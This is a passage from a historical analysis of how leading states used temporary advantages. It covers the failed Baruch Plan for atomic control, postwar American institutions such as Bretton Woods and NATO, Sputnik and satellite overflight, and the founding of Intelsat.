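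Ownership by the Authority would also have made violations easier to identify. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would be a "red light", whatever its owner intended. If governments were allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to prove that a particular mine had a military purpose.

A country might still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and no United Nations guard could stop a great power's army. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a decisive share. A seizure would unmistakably show hostile intent, and other governments could respond by taking over the plants on their own soil. Baruch later estimated that a country that seized a plant could make a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from nothing might need several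 years. The plan would therefore have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in exchange for perhaps a year's warning.

Denaturing was the weakest technical element. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with a large enough effort. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), many public questions about this led General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, to convene a group of the project's scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the consultants' hopes for denaturing misguided, and think the consultants could plausibly have known this at the time.

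The consultants left most of the timetable to negotiation but insisted that control of raw materials come first. The United States would disclose some theory during the talks, more when the Authority began work, and bomb designs only at the end. Acheson's committee estimated that the initial disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. It also stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened or on any other fixed date. The consultants added that if the system collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have its own plants and a favourable position.

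### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

Truman appointed Baruch to the United Nations commission in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and demanded changes. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international authority but reduced its control over mining, which left more room for private companies.

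Baruch's most prominent addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such punishment under the United Nations Charter, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this would add little to enforcement, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Council had voted. But the proposal gave the Soviet Union, which faced a majority of American allies on the Council, an obvious reason to refuse.

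Baruch also proposed that countries first agree on controls, put them into effective operation and establish punishments. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority full information about production.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed this order. He proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy them within three months after it took effect. One committee would organise the exchange of information and another would see that countries followed the agreement. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In July, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko denied that he wanted only national punishments, since the Security Council could impose sanctions too. But with the veto in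 place, the Council could not have imposed them on the Soviet Union or the United States. He also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | The Authority owns or leases the mines and runs the plants | The Authority owns or manages the plants; control of mines varies | National governments keep them |
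| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a date to be negotiated | The United States gives them up after controls are working | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Violations | Other countries see the warning and can use plants of their own | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National laws, and Council sanctions subject to veto |

The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested to Stalin that the Soviet disarmament proposal should include an institution for international control, created through the Security Council. His cable is among the documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Molotov's suggestion was still far from international ownership, and a body under the Security Council would remain subject to the veto.

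Baruch submitted his final recommendations on 5 December. Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate on 17 December, saying he needed more time to study them, and spoke again only in the closing session, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. At the end of the month ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention was in practice a veto, because a control system without the Soviet Union would not have covered America's only likely rival. The commission sent its report to the Security Council on 31 December. Discussion continued into 1948, but the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, according to the US Energy Department's OSTI history *International Control*.

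### Four explanations for the failure

Stalin may have been determined to refuse any plan. He ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, almost ten months before Baruch's speech, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused that decision. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also think Stalin was unlikely to have accepted any form of control, since he did not seem to fear an arms race and thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces.

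The decree of August 1945 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a government may build a weapon as a bargaining chip or in case negotiations fail. The United States also continued its own programme during the talks. Stalin's hostility to foreign inspectors is stronger evidence, because any plan acceptable to Washington would have let foreigners look for uranium and secret factories in the Soviet Union.

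The American terms would have been hard for any Soviet leader to accept. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits early and give up the right to build its own plants, while the United States went on making bombs. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States was asking for both kinds of information before deciding whether to proceed. If the talks had then broken down, the survey of deposits could have served as a list of targets, at a time when some American officers favoured preventive war.

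Baruch does not deserve all the blame for this. Lilienthal's consultants had also put raw materials first and left open when the United States would stop making bombs. The underlying difficulty was that only the United States had the weapon. Baruch's sequence placed most of the early risk on the Soviet Union, while Gromyko's placed nearly all of it on the United States. Inspection posed a similar problem. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a threat to the survival of the Soviet state.

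American domestic politics made agreement harder still. Reports of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 reduced public support for sharing anything. Scientists who favoured international control spent much of that year campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine the international plan. They largely succeeded at home, where the McMahon Act, signed by Truman on 1 August, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. But the Act also barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries, including Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This gave Soviet diplomats reason to doubt that Congress would ever release what Baruch had promised for the later stages. It can't have been why they rejected his plan in June, however, because the Act became law six weeks after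 Gromyko's speech.

Secrecy probably did more damage by making American leaders complacent. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's belief in a long American nuclear monopoly to Groves. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected the Soviet Union to find good uranium much sooner, but wartime secrecy rules kept them from arguing this openly. Because Truman expected the monopoly to last, he had less reason to make painful concessions to get a treaty.

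Both governments were also insincere, at least by the time they were negotiating. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had lost any hope it had of an agreement and was continuing the talks for propaganda. Baruch's team thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no agreement to a less favourable one. Historians believe the Soviet government did not expect the Americans to accept Gromyko's proposal, and made it for propaganda and perhaps to learn about the American programme. The Soviet documents show that Stalin and Molotov paid careful attention to their position at the United Nations, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

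The United States set off two atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946, the first of them 17 days after Baruch had offered to give up such weapons. The tests owed a good deal to rivalry between the armed services, and nothing in Baruch's plan forbade them. They are better evidence of poor coordination, or of indifference to how the plan looked from Moscow, than of a decision to wreck the talks. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan, and American insincerity was partly a result of Truman losing interest as he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy.

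Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. The strongest were Stalin's opposition to inspectors and the difficulty of ordering the stages safely for both sides. Better politics in Washington and more honest negotiators would have improved the proposal but probably not removed either obstacle.

### Why a radical plan won support

It is surprising that a government offered to surrender its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. The United Nations Charter imposed nothing nearly as intrusive on its members, and nobody was seriously proposing similar controls on other weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons for the offer. Many people believed that any future major war would destroy whole cities. They had just lived through a catastrophic war that ordinary diplomacy had failed to prevent, and governments were already creating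 new international institutions. The atomic scientists, who had enormous prestige, campaigned for the plan.

It also had support from people who cared mainly about American power. Some hoped to gain popularity by addressing the public's fears and to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. His position was weakening when he set up Acheson's committee, and Stimson was about to retire when he made his proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that officials near the end of their careers may be more willing to back idealistic policies because they have less to lose.

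Much of this support was shallow. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. The next month, 67 per cent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council. Those in government were hardly more steadfast. Baruch lost hope soon after the talks stalled, and by the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

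The coalition was large enough to make a proposal, but it depended on members who would leave as soon as the United States had to give something up. For example, Truman appointed Baruch because he needed someone conservatives would accept, and Baruch then made the terms harder for the Soviet Union to accept.

### What an earlier or more generous offer could have achieved

An offer would have had to come before August 1945 to precede Stalin's crash programme. Bohr made his proposal before then, and Truman had another opportunity when he met Stalin at Potsdam in July but avoided telling him clearly about the bomb. Telling him would have revealed little, because Soviet spies had already reported on the project, and it might have reduced the suspicion that followed. A treaty was much less likely. Bohr had no scheme for verification, and Roosevelt or Truman would have had to ask Stalin to accept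 foreign control over a technology whose importance became clear to him only after Hiroshima.

In 1946 the United States could have made a more generous offer by pausing bomb production during the talks, opening its own plants while inspectors surveyed Soviet mines, and dropping the argument about the veto. It would have given up less than most American leaders realised, because it had few bombs and was struggling to make more. Acheson's committee had estimated that the first disclosures would shorten the American lead by no more than a year.

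The US government had already given away useful information without getting anything in return. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an account of how the United States had developed the bomb. Groves supported publication and thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

A better offer might therefore have been worth making even if Stalin was likely to refuse. If he had refused a more equal exchange, Washington would have learned more about his intentions than it did when he refused Baruch's terms. But the president would have had to persuade a Congress alarmed by spies, and the Soviet Union would still have had to admit inspectors. A signed treaty might also have broken down within a few years. If the Authority had already built plants in several countries by then, their governments would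 have been closer to a bomb than before.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only radically different circumstances could have led to international control, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 and having more accommodating successors, or the two superpowers having equal conventional and nuclear forces. Equal forces, they argue, would have made it easier to find a bargain with the same terms for both. If they are right, the American nuclear monopoly gave the United States something to offer but also made a fair exchange harder to design. The two countries did not agree on limits to their strategic weapons until 1972, when both had thousands of them.

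## American institution-building after the Second World War

The Baruch Plan failed, but between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of most of the international bodies it wanted. These included the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), all of which still exist. The United States relied mainly on its economic advantage, which was easier to use than its atomic monopoly.

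### How large the advantage was

In 1945 the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods and held roughly two thirds of its monetary gold, though the Soviet Union kept its own gold reserves secret. The American share of total output is less certain, because Germany, Japan and much of Eastern Europe had no reliable national accounts at the end of the war. Common figures for 1945 run from a third to a half, but estimates that allow for price differences between countries give a little over a quarter by 1950. The 1945 figures also reflect an unusual year, when American factories were running at wartime capacity and many of their competitors were in ruins.

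America's economic lead would shrink as other countries recovered. *The Rules-Based International Order* (Trachtenberg, 2025) cites economists who explain Europe's rapid postwar growth largely as catching up after the Depression and two world wars. For some years, though, Europeans needed dollars to buy food, fuel and machinery, and only the United States could supply enough of them. Dollars were also far more useful in negotiations than atomic bombs, because the United States could refuse a loan without starting a war.

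### Ikenberry's argument

Ikenberry's *After Victory* is the best-known account of why a state as strong as the United States was in 1945 would use institutions to lock in a favourable order. Such a state could use its strength to win every dispute, but it would have to keep doing so, with less success as other states recovered. Rules agreed while it is strong can still suit it later. Ikenberry's *Power and liberal order* (2005) argues that a rule-based order "conserves its power, and extends its influence into the future".

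Ikenberry compares the limits a leading state must accept to those in a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept the result because its opponents cannot take everything or stay in office forever. When the gap in power is very wide, the leading state can offer more and weaker states have more reason to seek protection, so both sides gain from a bargain.

The other states must also believe that the leader will keep its word. Ikenberry thinks democracies are more convincing because foreign governments can see how they make decisions and can lobby the people who make them. Once the institutions exist, governments organise their affairs around them, which makes them harder to replace. By the time the leader has weakened, its partners may have more to lose from abandoning the rules than from keeping them.

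Ikenberry tests his theory against earlier settlements. Britain led in 1815, but several other powers were autocracies and could not make binding promises. In 1919 most of the Western powers were democracies and a deal was possible, and Ikenberry blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor American diplomacy. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if a failed case can be attributed to one man's character.

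The theory also assumes that American leaders were planning this far ahead. Trachtenberg finds little sign of it. In May 1942 Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and possibly China should police the world and disarm everyone else, including France. The policing powers would blockade a country that threatened the peace and, if necessary, bomb it. Trachtenberg thinks Paul Nitze was perhaps the only major American policymaker of the period who consciously thought about building an "order".

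Ikenberry knows about Roosevelt's plan, and his later books describe order-building as a "rolling" process that continued after the war. Institutions can lock in an advantage even if their founders were only dealing with immediate problems. But if Trachtenberg is right, the United States built them for reasons other than expected decline, and other governments could not count on a future leader to build institutions because it expected to decline.

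### Bretton Woods and the loan to Britain

In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design a monetary system. Governments would fix the value of their currencies, changing it only to correct serious imbalances, and the United States would give foreign governments gold for their dollars at $35 an ounce. The IMF would lend to members that ran short of foreign currency.

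The main designers were the British economist John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury. Keynes knew Britain would buy more abroad than it could pay for, so he wanted the new system to provide large overdrafts. In a 1941 paper that Trachtenberg cites, Keynes noted that Britain could not ask for American help directly but could win American interest with "an ambitious plan of an international complexion". His scheme would have allowed overdrafts of about $26 billion, and the United States, as the main creditor, might have had to finance most of them. The Americans refused, and the fund agreed at the conference was $8.8 billion, including $2.75 billion from the United States.

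Votes in the International Monetary Fund depended mostly on contributions. Under the shares set at Bretton Woods, the United States would have about 28 per cent and Britain about 13 per cent. Amending the rules required 80 per cent of the votes, so the United States could block any change on its own. In return for its privileges, it gave other governments access to credit and a legal right to turn their dollars into gold. Those governments promised to keep exchange rates steady and eventually to let traders exchange their currencies freely. The Americans had most of the money and largely set the terms of this bargain.

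Pressure was more obvious in the loan to Britain. The United States had stopped its wartime aid in August 1945, when Britain was badly short of dollars. In July 1946 Congress approved a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest, repayable over 50 years, which were terms no private lender would have offered. In return, Britain had to join the Bretton Woods institutions and, within a year of the loan taking effect, let foreigners convert the sterling they earned from current trade into dollars.

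Keynes was so angry after meeting American officials in March 1946 that he drafted an article urging Britain to stay out of the new institutions. Trachtenberg reports that others talked him out of publishing it, because Britain had to join to get the loan.

Britain made sterling convertible on 15 July 1947, as it had promised under American pressure, but it lacked the reserves to sustain convertibility. Foreign holders exchanged so much sterling for dollars that the government suspended convertibility on 20 August, after spending most of its American loan. The Americans accepted the suspension, and the main European currencies did not become convertible until the end of 1958. Harry Dexter White admitted in 1948 that the Bretton Woods institutions had achieved "much less than anticipated".

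### The Marshall Plan

Secretary of State George Marshall had proposed a larger programme in June 1947, before the sterling crisis. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave about $13 billion to 16 European countries and West Germany, mostly as grants. Britain and France received the largest amounts.

Countries that received Marshall Plan aid had to work out a joint recovery programme and reduce barriers to trade with one another. Governments that sold goods received as American grants had to put the proceeds into a special account and needed American consent to spend most of the money. The United States let the Europeans keep restrictions on imports from America while they rebuilt. It provided the aid partly because it wanted trading partners and feared that poverty would help Communist parties. The Soviet Union attended the first talks but walked out and made its Eastern European allies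 refuse the aid.

The Marshall Plan was the most generous of the American programmes, and it probably did more for the Bretton Woods system than the IMF did. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, whom Trachtenberg quotes, points out that Europe was already growing fast before its currencies became convertible. Trachtenberg adds that the Europeans rebuilt their reserves with money the United States transferred for Cold War purposes, rather than by drawing on the IMF. The United States used its wealth to strengthen its allies, which did not require a permanent limit on American power.

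### NATO

In the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, twelve countries agreed to treat an armed attack on any one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. The United States had traditionally refused to join peacetime alliances. But the treaty required each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary", and after 20 years any member could leave on a year's notice.

Western European governments had asked for an American commitment, so the United States had little need to press them at first. But in 1950 it threatened not to send combat troops unless they agreed to the rapid rearmament of West Germany. The Europeans, above all the West Germans, would not cooperate, and the Americans had to change their policy. In 1954 the French refused to ratify a treaty for a joint European army that President Eisenhower badly wanted.

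Trachtenberg agrees with Ikenberry that NATO made the American commitment more believable. An alliance that included even Luxembourg and Iceland seemed to defend Western civilisation as a whole, and leaving it would be harder for the United States than withdrawing a promise to West Germany alone. He does not think NATO did much to restrain the United States. The Americans kept a separate military command in Europe so that they could act without the alliance. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962 they planned with Britain and France through a body outside NATO, and were prepared to go ahead alone if those two refused. When the United States did give way to the Europeans, it was because it needed them as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and it would have needed them even without a treaty.

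Trachtenberg also doubts that the Europeans had agreed to follow American leadership in return. French President Charles de Gaulle thought the United States was defending Europe in its own interest, so the Europeans owed it nothing. He called NATO a device for hiding American domination. Trachtenberg argues that the alliance gave countries such as France more freedom, because they could disagree with the United States without worrying much that it would abandon them. If so, NATO was valuable to its weaker members even though it hardly limited the United States.

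### Objections to the theory

Many critics think that the limits on American power were too weak to explain much. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that interlocking institutions effectively limit a dominant state. Porter (2018) argues that the United States often broke or stretched the rules it expected others to follow. For example, Ronald Reagan championed free trade but doubled the proportion of imports subject to restrictions. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis of 1956, Eisenhower told Britain, a NATO ally, that it would get no loans without a ceasefire. Suez shows how bluntly the United States could coerce a close ally, but it is poor evidence that the United States ignored rules, because Eisenhower was opposing an invasion.

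Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to lock in other countries while leaving itself as free as possible, but maintains that it could not avoid accepting some limits. One of Porter's examples supports him. George W. Bush raised steel tariffs in 2002 and dropped them 20 months later, when the European Union threatened to retaliate. A World Trade Organization ruling against the tariffs had given it the legal right to do so. But the ruling was effective because the European market was large enough for the threat to hurt, and a small country with the same ruling would have had much less influence.

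Others credit the Soviet threat with holding the order together. This objection is hard to dismiss, because the Marshall Plan and NATO both came after relations with Moscow had broken down. Ikenberry himself writes that without the Cold War the alliance would probably not have become so intense and formal. He therefore looks for evidence in the years after 1991. Kenneth Waltz, a leading member of the realist school, which explains international politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected other states to combine against the United States once the Soviet Union had gone. Ikenberry (2001) replied in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* that Germany and Japan had stayed close to Washington and that NATO and the US-Japan alliance had deepened their ties.

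The alliances outlasted the Soviet threat in the 1990s, but this does not show that they could outlast American strength. Ikenberry's theory predicts that partners will keep to the rules when the leader is declining, and in the 1990s the United States was getting further ahead. By his own figures, the American economy grew by 26 per cent between 1990 and 1998, Europe's by 17 per cent and Japan's by 7 per cent. The realist William Wohlforth argued that other countries did not combine against the United States because it was too strong for them to succeed.

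Porter's other main objection is that the order rested on force, especially outside Europe. He lists governments that the United States overthrew or tried to overthrow, including those of Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Portugal, a dictatorship, was a founding member of NATO, which fits poorly with the idea that the order depended on promises between democracies. Glaser (2019) makes a related criticism, that the concept of a liberal order focuses on relations between members and neglects their relations with non-members.

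Ikenberry grants that American interventions in Latin America give critics "ample material". He describes American alliances in East Asia as a "hub and spoke" system, in which each country deals separately with Washington and the United States can more easily use patronage. His theory is mainly about relations among the industrial democracies, so coups elsewhere do not refute it, but they do show that the United States bargained with perhaps a few dozen countries while using much harsher methods on others.

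### The end of the gold promise

The Bretton Woods rules are the clearest test of whether an institution can bind its founder. After the European currencies became convertible in 1958, foreign governments accumulated dollars faster than the United States could back them with gold. A country with a persistent deficit could in principle devalue, but the dollar was the system's central currency, which governments held because they believed it was as good as gold. If they had all asked for gold at once, the United States could not have paid.

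For thirteen years American officials changed policy to avoid this. They restricted investment abroad, asked surplus countries for help, and considered the balance of payments when deciding where to station troops. Trachtenberg reports that by the early 1970s they had come to see the system their country had founded as a straitjacket. President Richard Nixon broke the American promise to exchange dollars for gold in August 1971, when keeping it had become too burdensome.

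Floating exchange rates did not bring back the economic warfare of the 1930s, despite warnings from supporters of the old system. Trachtenberg measures openness as imports plus exports divided by output. For the world, this rose only from about 22 to 24 percent in the 1960s, then reached 61 percent by 2008. He concludes that institutions can cause disorder and that removing one can improve matters. The figures show that trade did not depend on fixed rates, but they don't show how much of its later growth came from abandoning them, because cheaper transport, new trade agreements and China's opening to the world economy also contributed.

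The IMF lost its main task but kept lending to countries in financial trouble. The American share of the votes has fallen to about 16.5 per cent, too little to block an amendment under the original 80 per cent rule. But members had raised the threshold to 85 per cent, so the United States kept its veto. This is a kind of lock-in, but it preserves an American privilege and doesn't limit American power. NATO also outlived its original purpose and later admitted many of the Soviet Union's former allies.

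### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies, including the United Nations climate convention but not the IMF, the World Bank or NATO.

In February 2026, Maben asked John Ikenberry whether global institutions could survive a full American withdrawal (*John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, 2026). Ikenberry thought the order had become more likely to collapse because the Trump administration was actively trying to dismantle it, but he called the institutions "very hard to kill". He thought some would become smaller or poorer and others would come under more Chinese influence, but countries such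 as Canada, Japan and Australia had their own reasons to keep them going. A later American government could then rejoin.

Ikenberry pointed out that the president cannot withdraw the United States from NATO without Congress, although he can make the alliance less effective without leaving. This restriction comes from a 2023 law, which Congress could repeal. The treaty itself requires only a year's notice.

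An institution's survival is therefore weak evidence that it binds the state that built it. The World Health Organization can continue for decades without the United States, and NATO can keep its headquarters and members even if Europeans stop believing that the Americans would defend them. The institutions made some American choices harder, as the steel tariffs and the long defence of the promise to convert dollars into gold show, but they did not prevent a determined president from abandoning commitments he no longer thought worthwhile.

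The withdrawals also cast doubt on Ikenberry's claim that democracy makes a leader's promises more credible. *After Victory* argues that the openness of American politics reassured other countries. In 2026 Ikenberry told Maben that polarised societies find it harder to make international commitments, since a president who favours them may be replaced by an opponent after only four or eight years. He thought the United States could regain trust only if Congress reduced the president's power to act by executive order and took back its role in tariffs and security.

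## Early leads in space: Sputnik and communications satellites

The United States built its postwar institutions on a broad economic advantage. In the early years of spaceflight, both superpowers tried to use much narrower leads. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957 and gained great prestige but little lasting benefit. The United States led in communications satellites by the early 1960s and used that lead to found Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global satellite system.

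### How the Soviet Union came first

Sputnik was an aluminium sphere weighing 84 kilograms. According to NASA, it had already passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, when Radio Moscow announced it. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, reached orbit less than four months later, on 31 January 1958.

Six days after Sputnik's launch, CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union had combined its satellite and intercontinental missile programmes, according to the council's minutes (National Security Council, 1957). The United States had kept them apart. Its satellite project, Vanguard, was developing a separate rocket and had orders not to interfere with work on missiles. At the same meeting, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles said that launching first had never been a major American objective.

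The United States could probably have launched sooner. In 1955 a committee chose Vanguard, a Navy project, over an Army proposal from the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. According to The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy*, one vote decided the choice, and the Navy scored well on its satellite and tracking system. After Sputnik the government also turned to the Army, and on 8 November von Braun's team received the order to prepare a launch. Vanguard's first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December. Von Braun's team had Explorer 1 in orbit twelve weeks after the order.

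The Soviet lead in lifting power was larger. Sputnik 2, launched on 3 November 1957, carried a 508-kilogram payload, including a dog, while Explorer 1 weighed about 14 kilograms. Soviet engineers had designed their rocket to carry a heavy nuclear warhead, and the United States did not match its lifting power until the 1960s.

### Prestige and the American reaction

Dulles thought Soviet propaganda about Sputnik was aimed mainly at poorer countries and meant to persuade them that communism produced better science. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, called the first foreign reactions "pretty somber". Allied governments stayed firm but wanted reassurance that the Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States, and neutral countries congratulated themselves on their neutrality. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, doubted that many governments would change sides,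 since each superpower could still destroy the other.

Stassen seems to have been right. Sputnik won admirers for the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev used it to support his boasts about missiles, but no Western government made a major concession because of it. The Soviet government offered to carry American instruments on one of its satellites. Quarles wanted a good reason to refuse, because the American instruments were better and the United States would lose more than it gained.

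Eisenhower tried to prevent a race. He told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air", and told the National Security Council to stand by the existing satellite programme. But Arthur Larson, who ran the government's overseas information agency, warned that repeated defeats would do tremendous damage and suggested aiming for a manned satellite or the Moon. Many Americans took Sputnik as proof that the Soviet Union had a working intercontinental missile. NASA considers Eisenhower's failure to foresee this psychological effect his greatest error in the crisis.

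In 1958 Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) attributes both laws to worry about Soviet competition in technology. NASA's budget reached almost $6 billion in 1966, more than 4 per cent of federal spending. Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, which made him the first person in space, also contributed to this growth, since President Kennedy chose the Moon as a goal only afterwards. Soviet successes had drawn the United States, a much richer country, into a contest it had not been trying hard to win.

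Moscow could not have avoided this by waiting, though it could have boasted less about its missiles. The United States had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. If the Soviet Union had held back, it would probably have launched second.

### Freedom of overflight

The most durable result of Sputnik was a right of passage for satellites over other countries, which American planners had wanted. Countries have sovereignty over their airspace, but in 1955 no rule defined how high it extended. Eisenhower feared a surprise attack and wanted photographs of Soviet territory. In February 1955 a panel of scientists advised him to launch a small scientific satellite first, to establish this right for later military satellites. The Space Review credits the idea to Richard Bissell, a CIA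 official who ran the U-2 spy plane programme.

The National Security Council endorsed the plan on 26 May 1955, and Eisenhower approved it the next day. Hall (1992), in *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, calls the scientific satellite a "stalking horse" for the military ones. The public announcement in July presented the satellite purely as a contribution to science. Officials kept the military connection secret for decades, but a fully declassified copy of the policy gives "intelligence purposes" as one justification.

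The Soviet Union then set the precedent itself with Sputnik. Quarles told the council that the satellite had flown over practically every country without a single protest. He had already told Eisenhower that the Russians had done the United States "a good turn, unintentionally", and the president had responded by asking about a reconnaissance satellite.

It helped that the Soviet Union had gone first, because it was the country most likely to object to satellite overflight. It had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection, known as Open Skies, and had protested when U-2s began flying over its territory in 1956. But there is no good evidence that Eisenhower deliberately let the Soviets win the race. The policy he approved in 1955 predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever country launched first.

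American officials also had to protect the precedent. In October 1957 Quarles told the Air Force to stop considering satellites as carriers for nuclear weapons, over the objections of its generals. Hall reports that Eisenhower's administration limited work on offensive space weapons to studies, because deploying them might threaten free passage. In 1959 a United Nations committee, which the Soviet Union was boycotting, accepted that spacecraft could fly over any country, but only for peaceful purposes.

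As late as 1962, the Soviet government proposed a ban on using satellites to gather intelligence. It dropped the demand the following year, when it had reconnaissance satellites of its own. Sputnik had made it hard for Moscow to keep objecting to overflight in general, but Moscow's own use of spy satellites probably did more to end the dispute.

### The founding of Intelsat

The American lead in communications satellites was longer. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) dates the first American communications satellite to 1958, the first Soviet one to 1965 and the first European one to 1974. France launched a small satellite on its own rocket in 1965, but Western Europe had no rocket powerful enough for large communications satellites until Ariane first flew in 1979.

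The telephone company AT&T wanted to build a communications satellite system by itself. It favoured satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Kennedy's government expected such a system to serve mainly the profitable routes between rich countries, but the government wanted to win support in poorer ones. In August 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with three of its fifteen directors appointed by the president. Comsat was to build a global system with other countries. The government committed itself to this plan before consulting those countries, though it would need their cooperation in any case for ground stations and radio frequencies.

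The interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Under its terms, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member paid a fixed percentage of the estimated $200 million cost and held the same percentage of the satellites and the votes. Comsat, representing the United States, had 61 per cent, Britain had 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent.

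The United States could therefore block anything, but it could not make important decisions alone. Choosing the type of satellite, approving budgets and placing large contracts all required 12.5 percentage points of the vote beyond the American share. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, 8.5 points were enough for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the United States could then go ahead without any European votes.

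European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. Joining Intelsat gave them satellite service, a return on their investment and a chance to compete for contracts. They could also use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts in the system's equipment without paying royalties, although this did not apply to launchers.

The agreement was also temporary. The United States had to call a conference to negotiate permanent terms after Intelsat's committee reported, no later than the start of 1969. Everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. That gave the Europeans a reason to hold out for better terms, but an interim agreement let them have the service at once and bargain later from a stronger position.

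In return, the United States controlled the early decisions. It secured a system of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

### What the United States gave up and kept

The members agreed on permanent terms in 1971, and these took effect on 12 February 1973. The text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

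| | 1964 agreement | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Fixed shares, based on expected telephone traffic | Actual use of the satellites |
| American votes | 61 per cent at first, never below about 50.6 | At most 40 per cent |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 in some cases | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition until 1979 |
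| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority. But it no longer had a veto, because the board could also act if all but three of its governors agreed, whatever share of the votes those in agreement held. American negotiators had also wanted to keep the ban on regional systems, but they failed.

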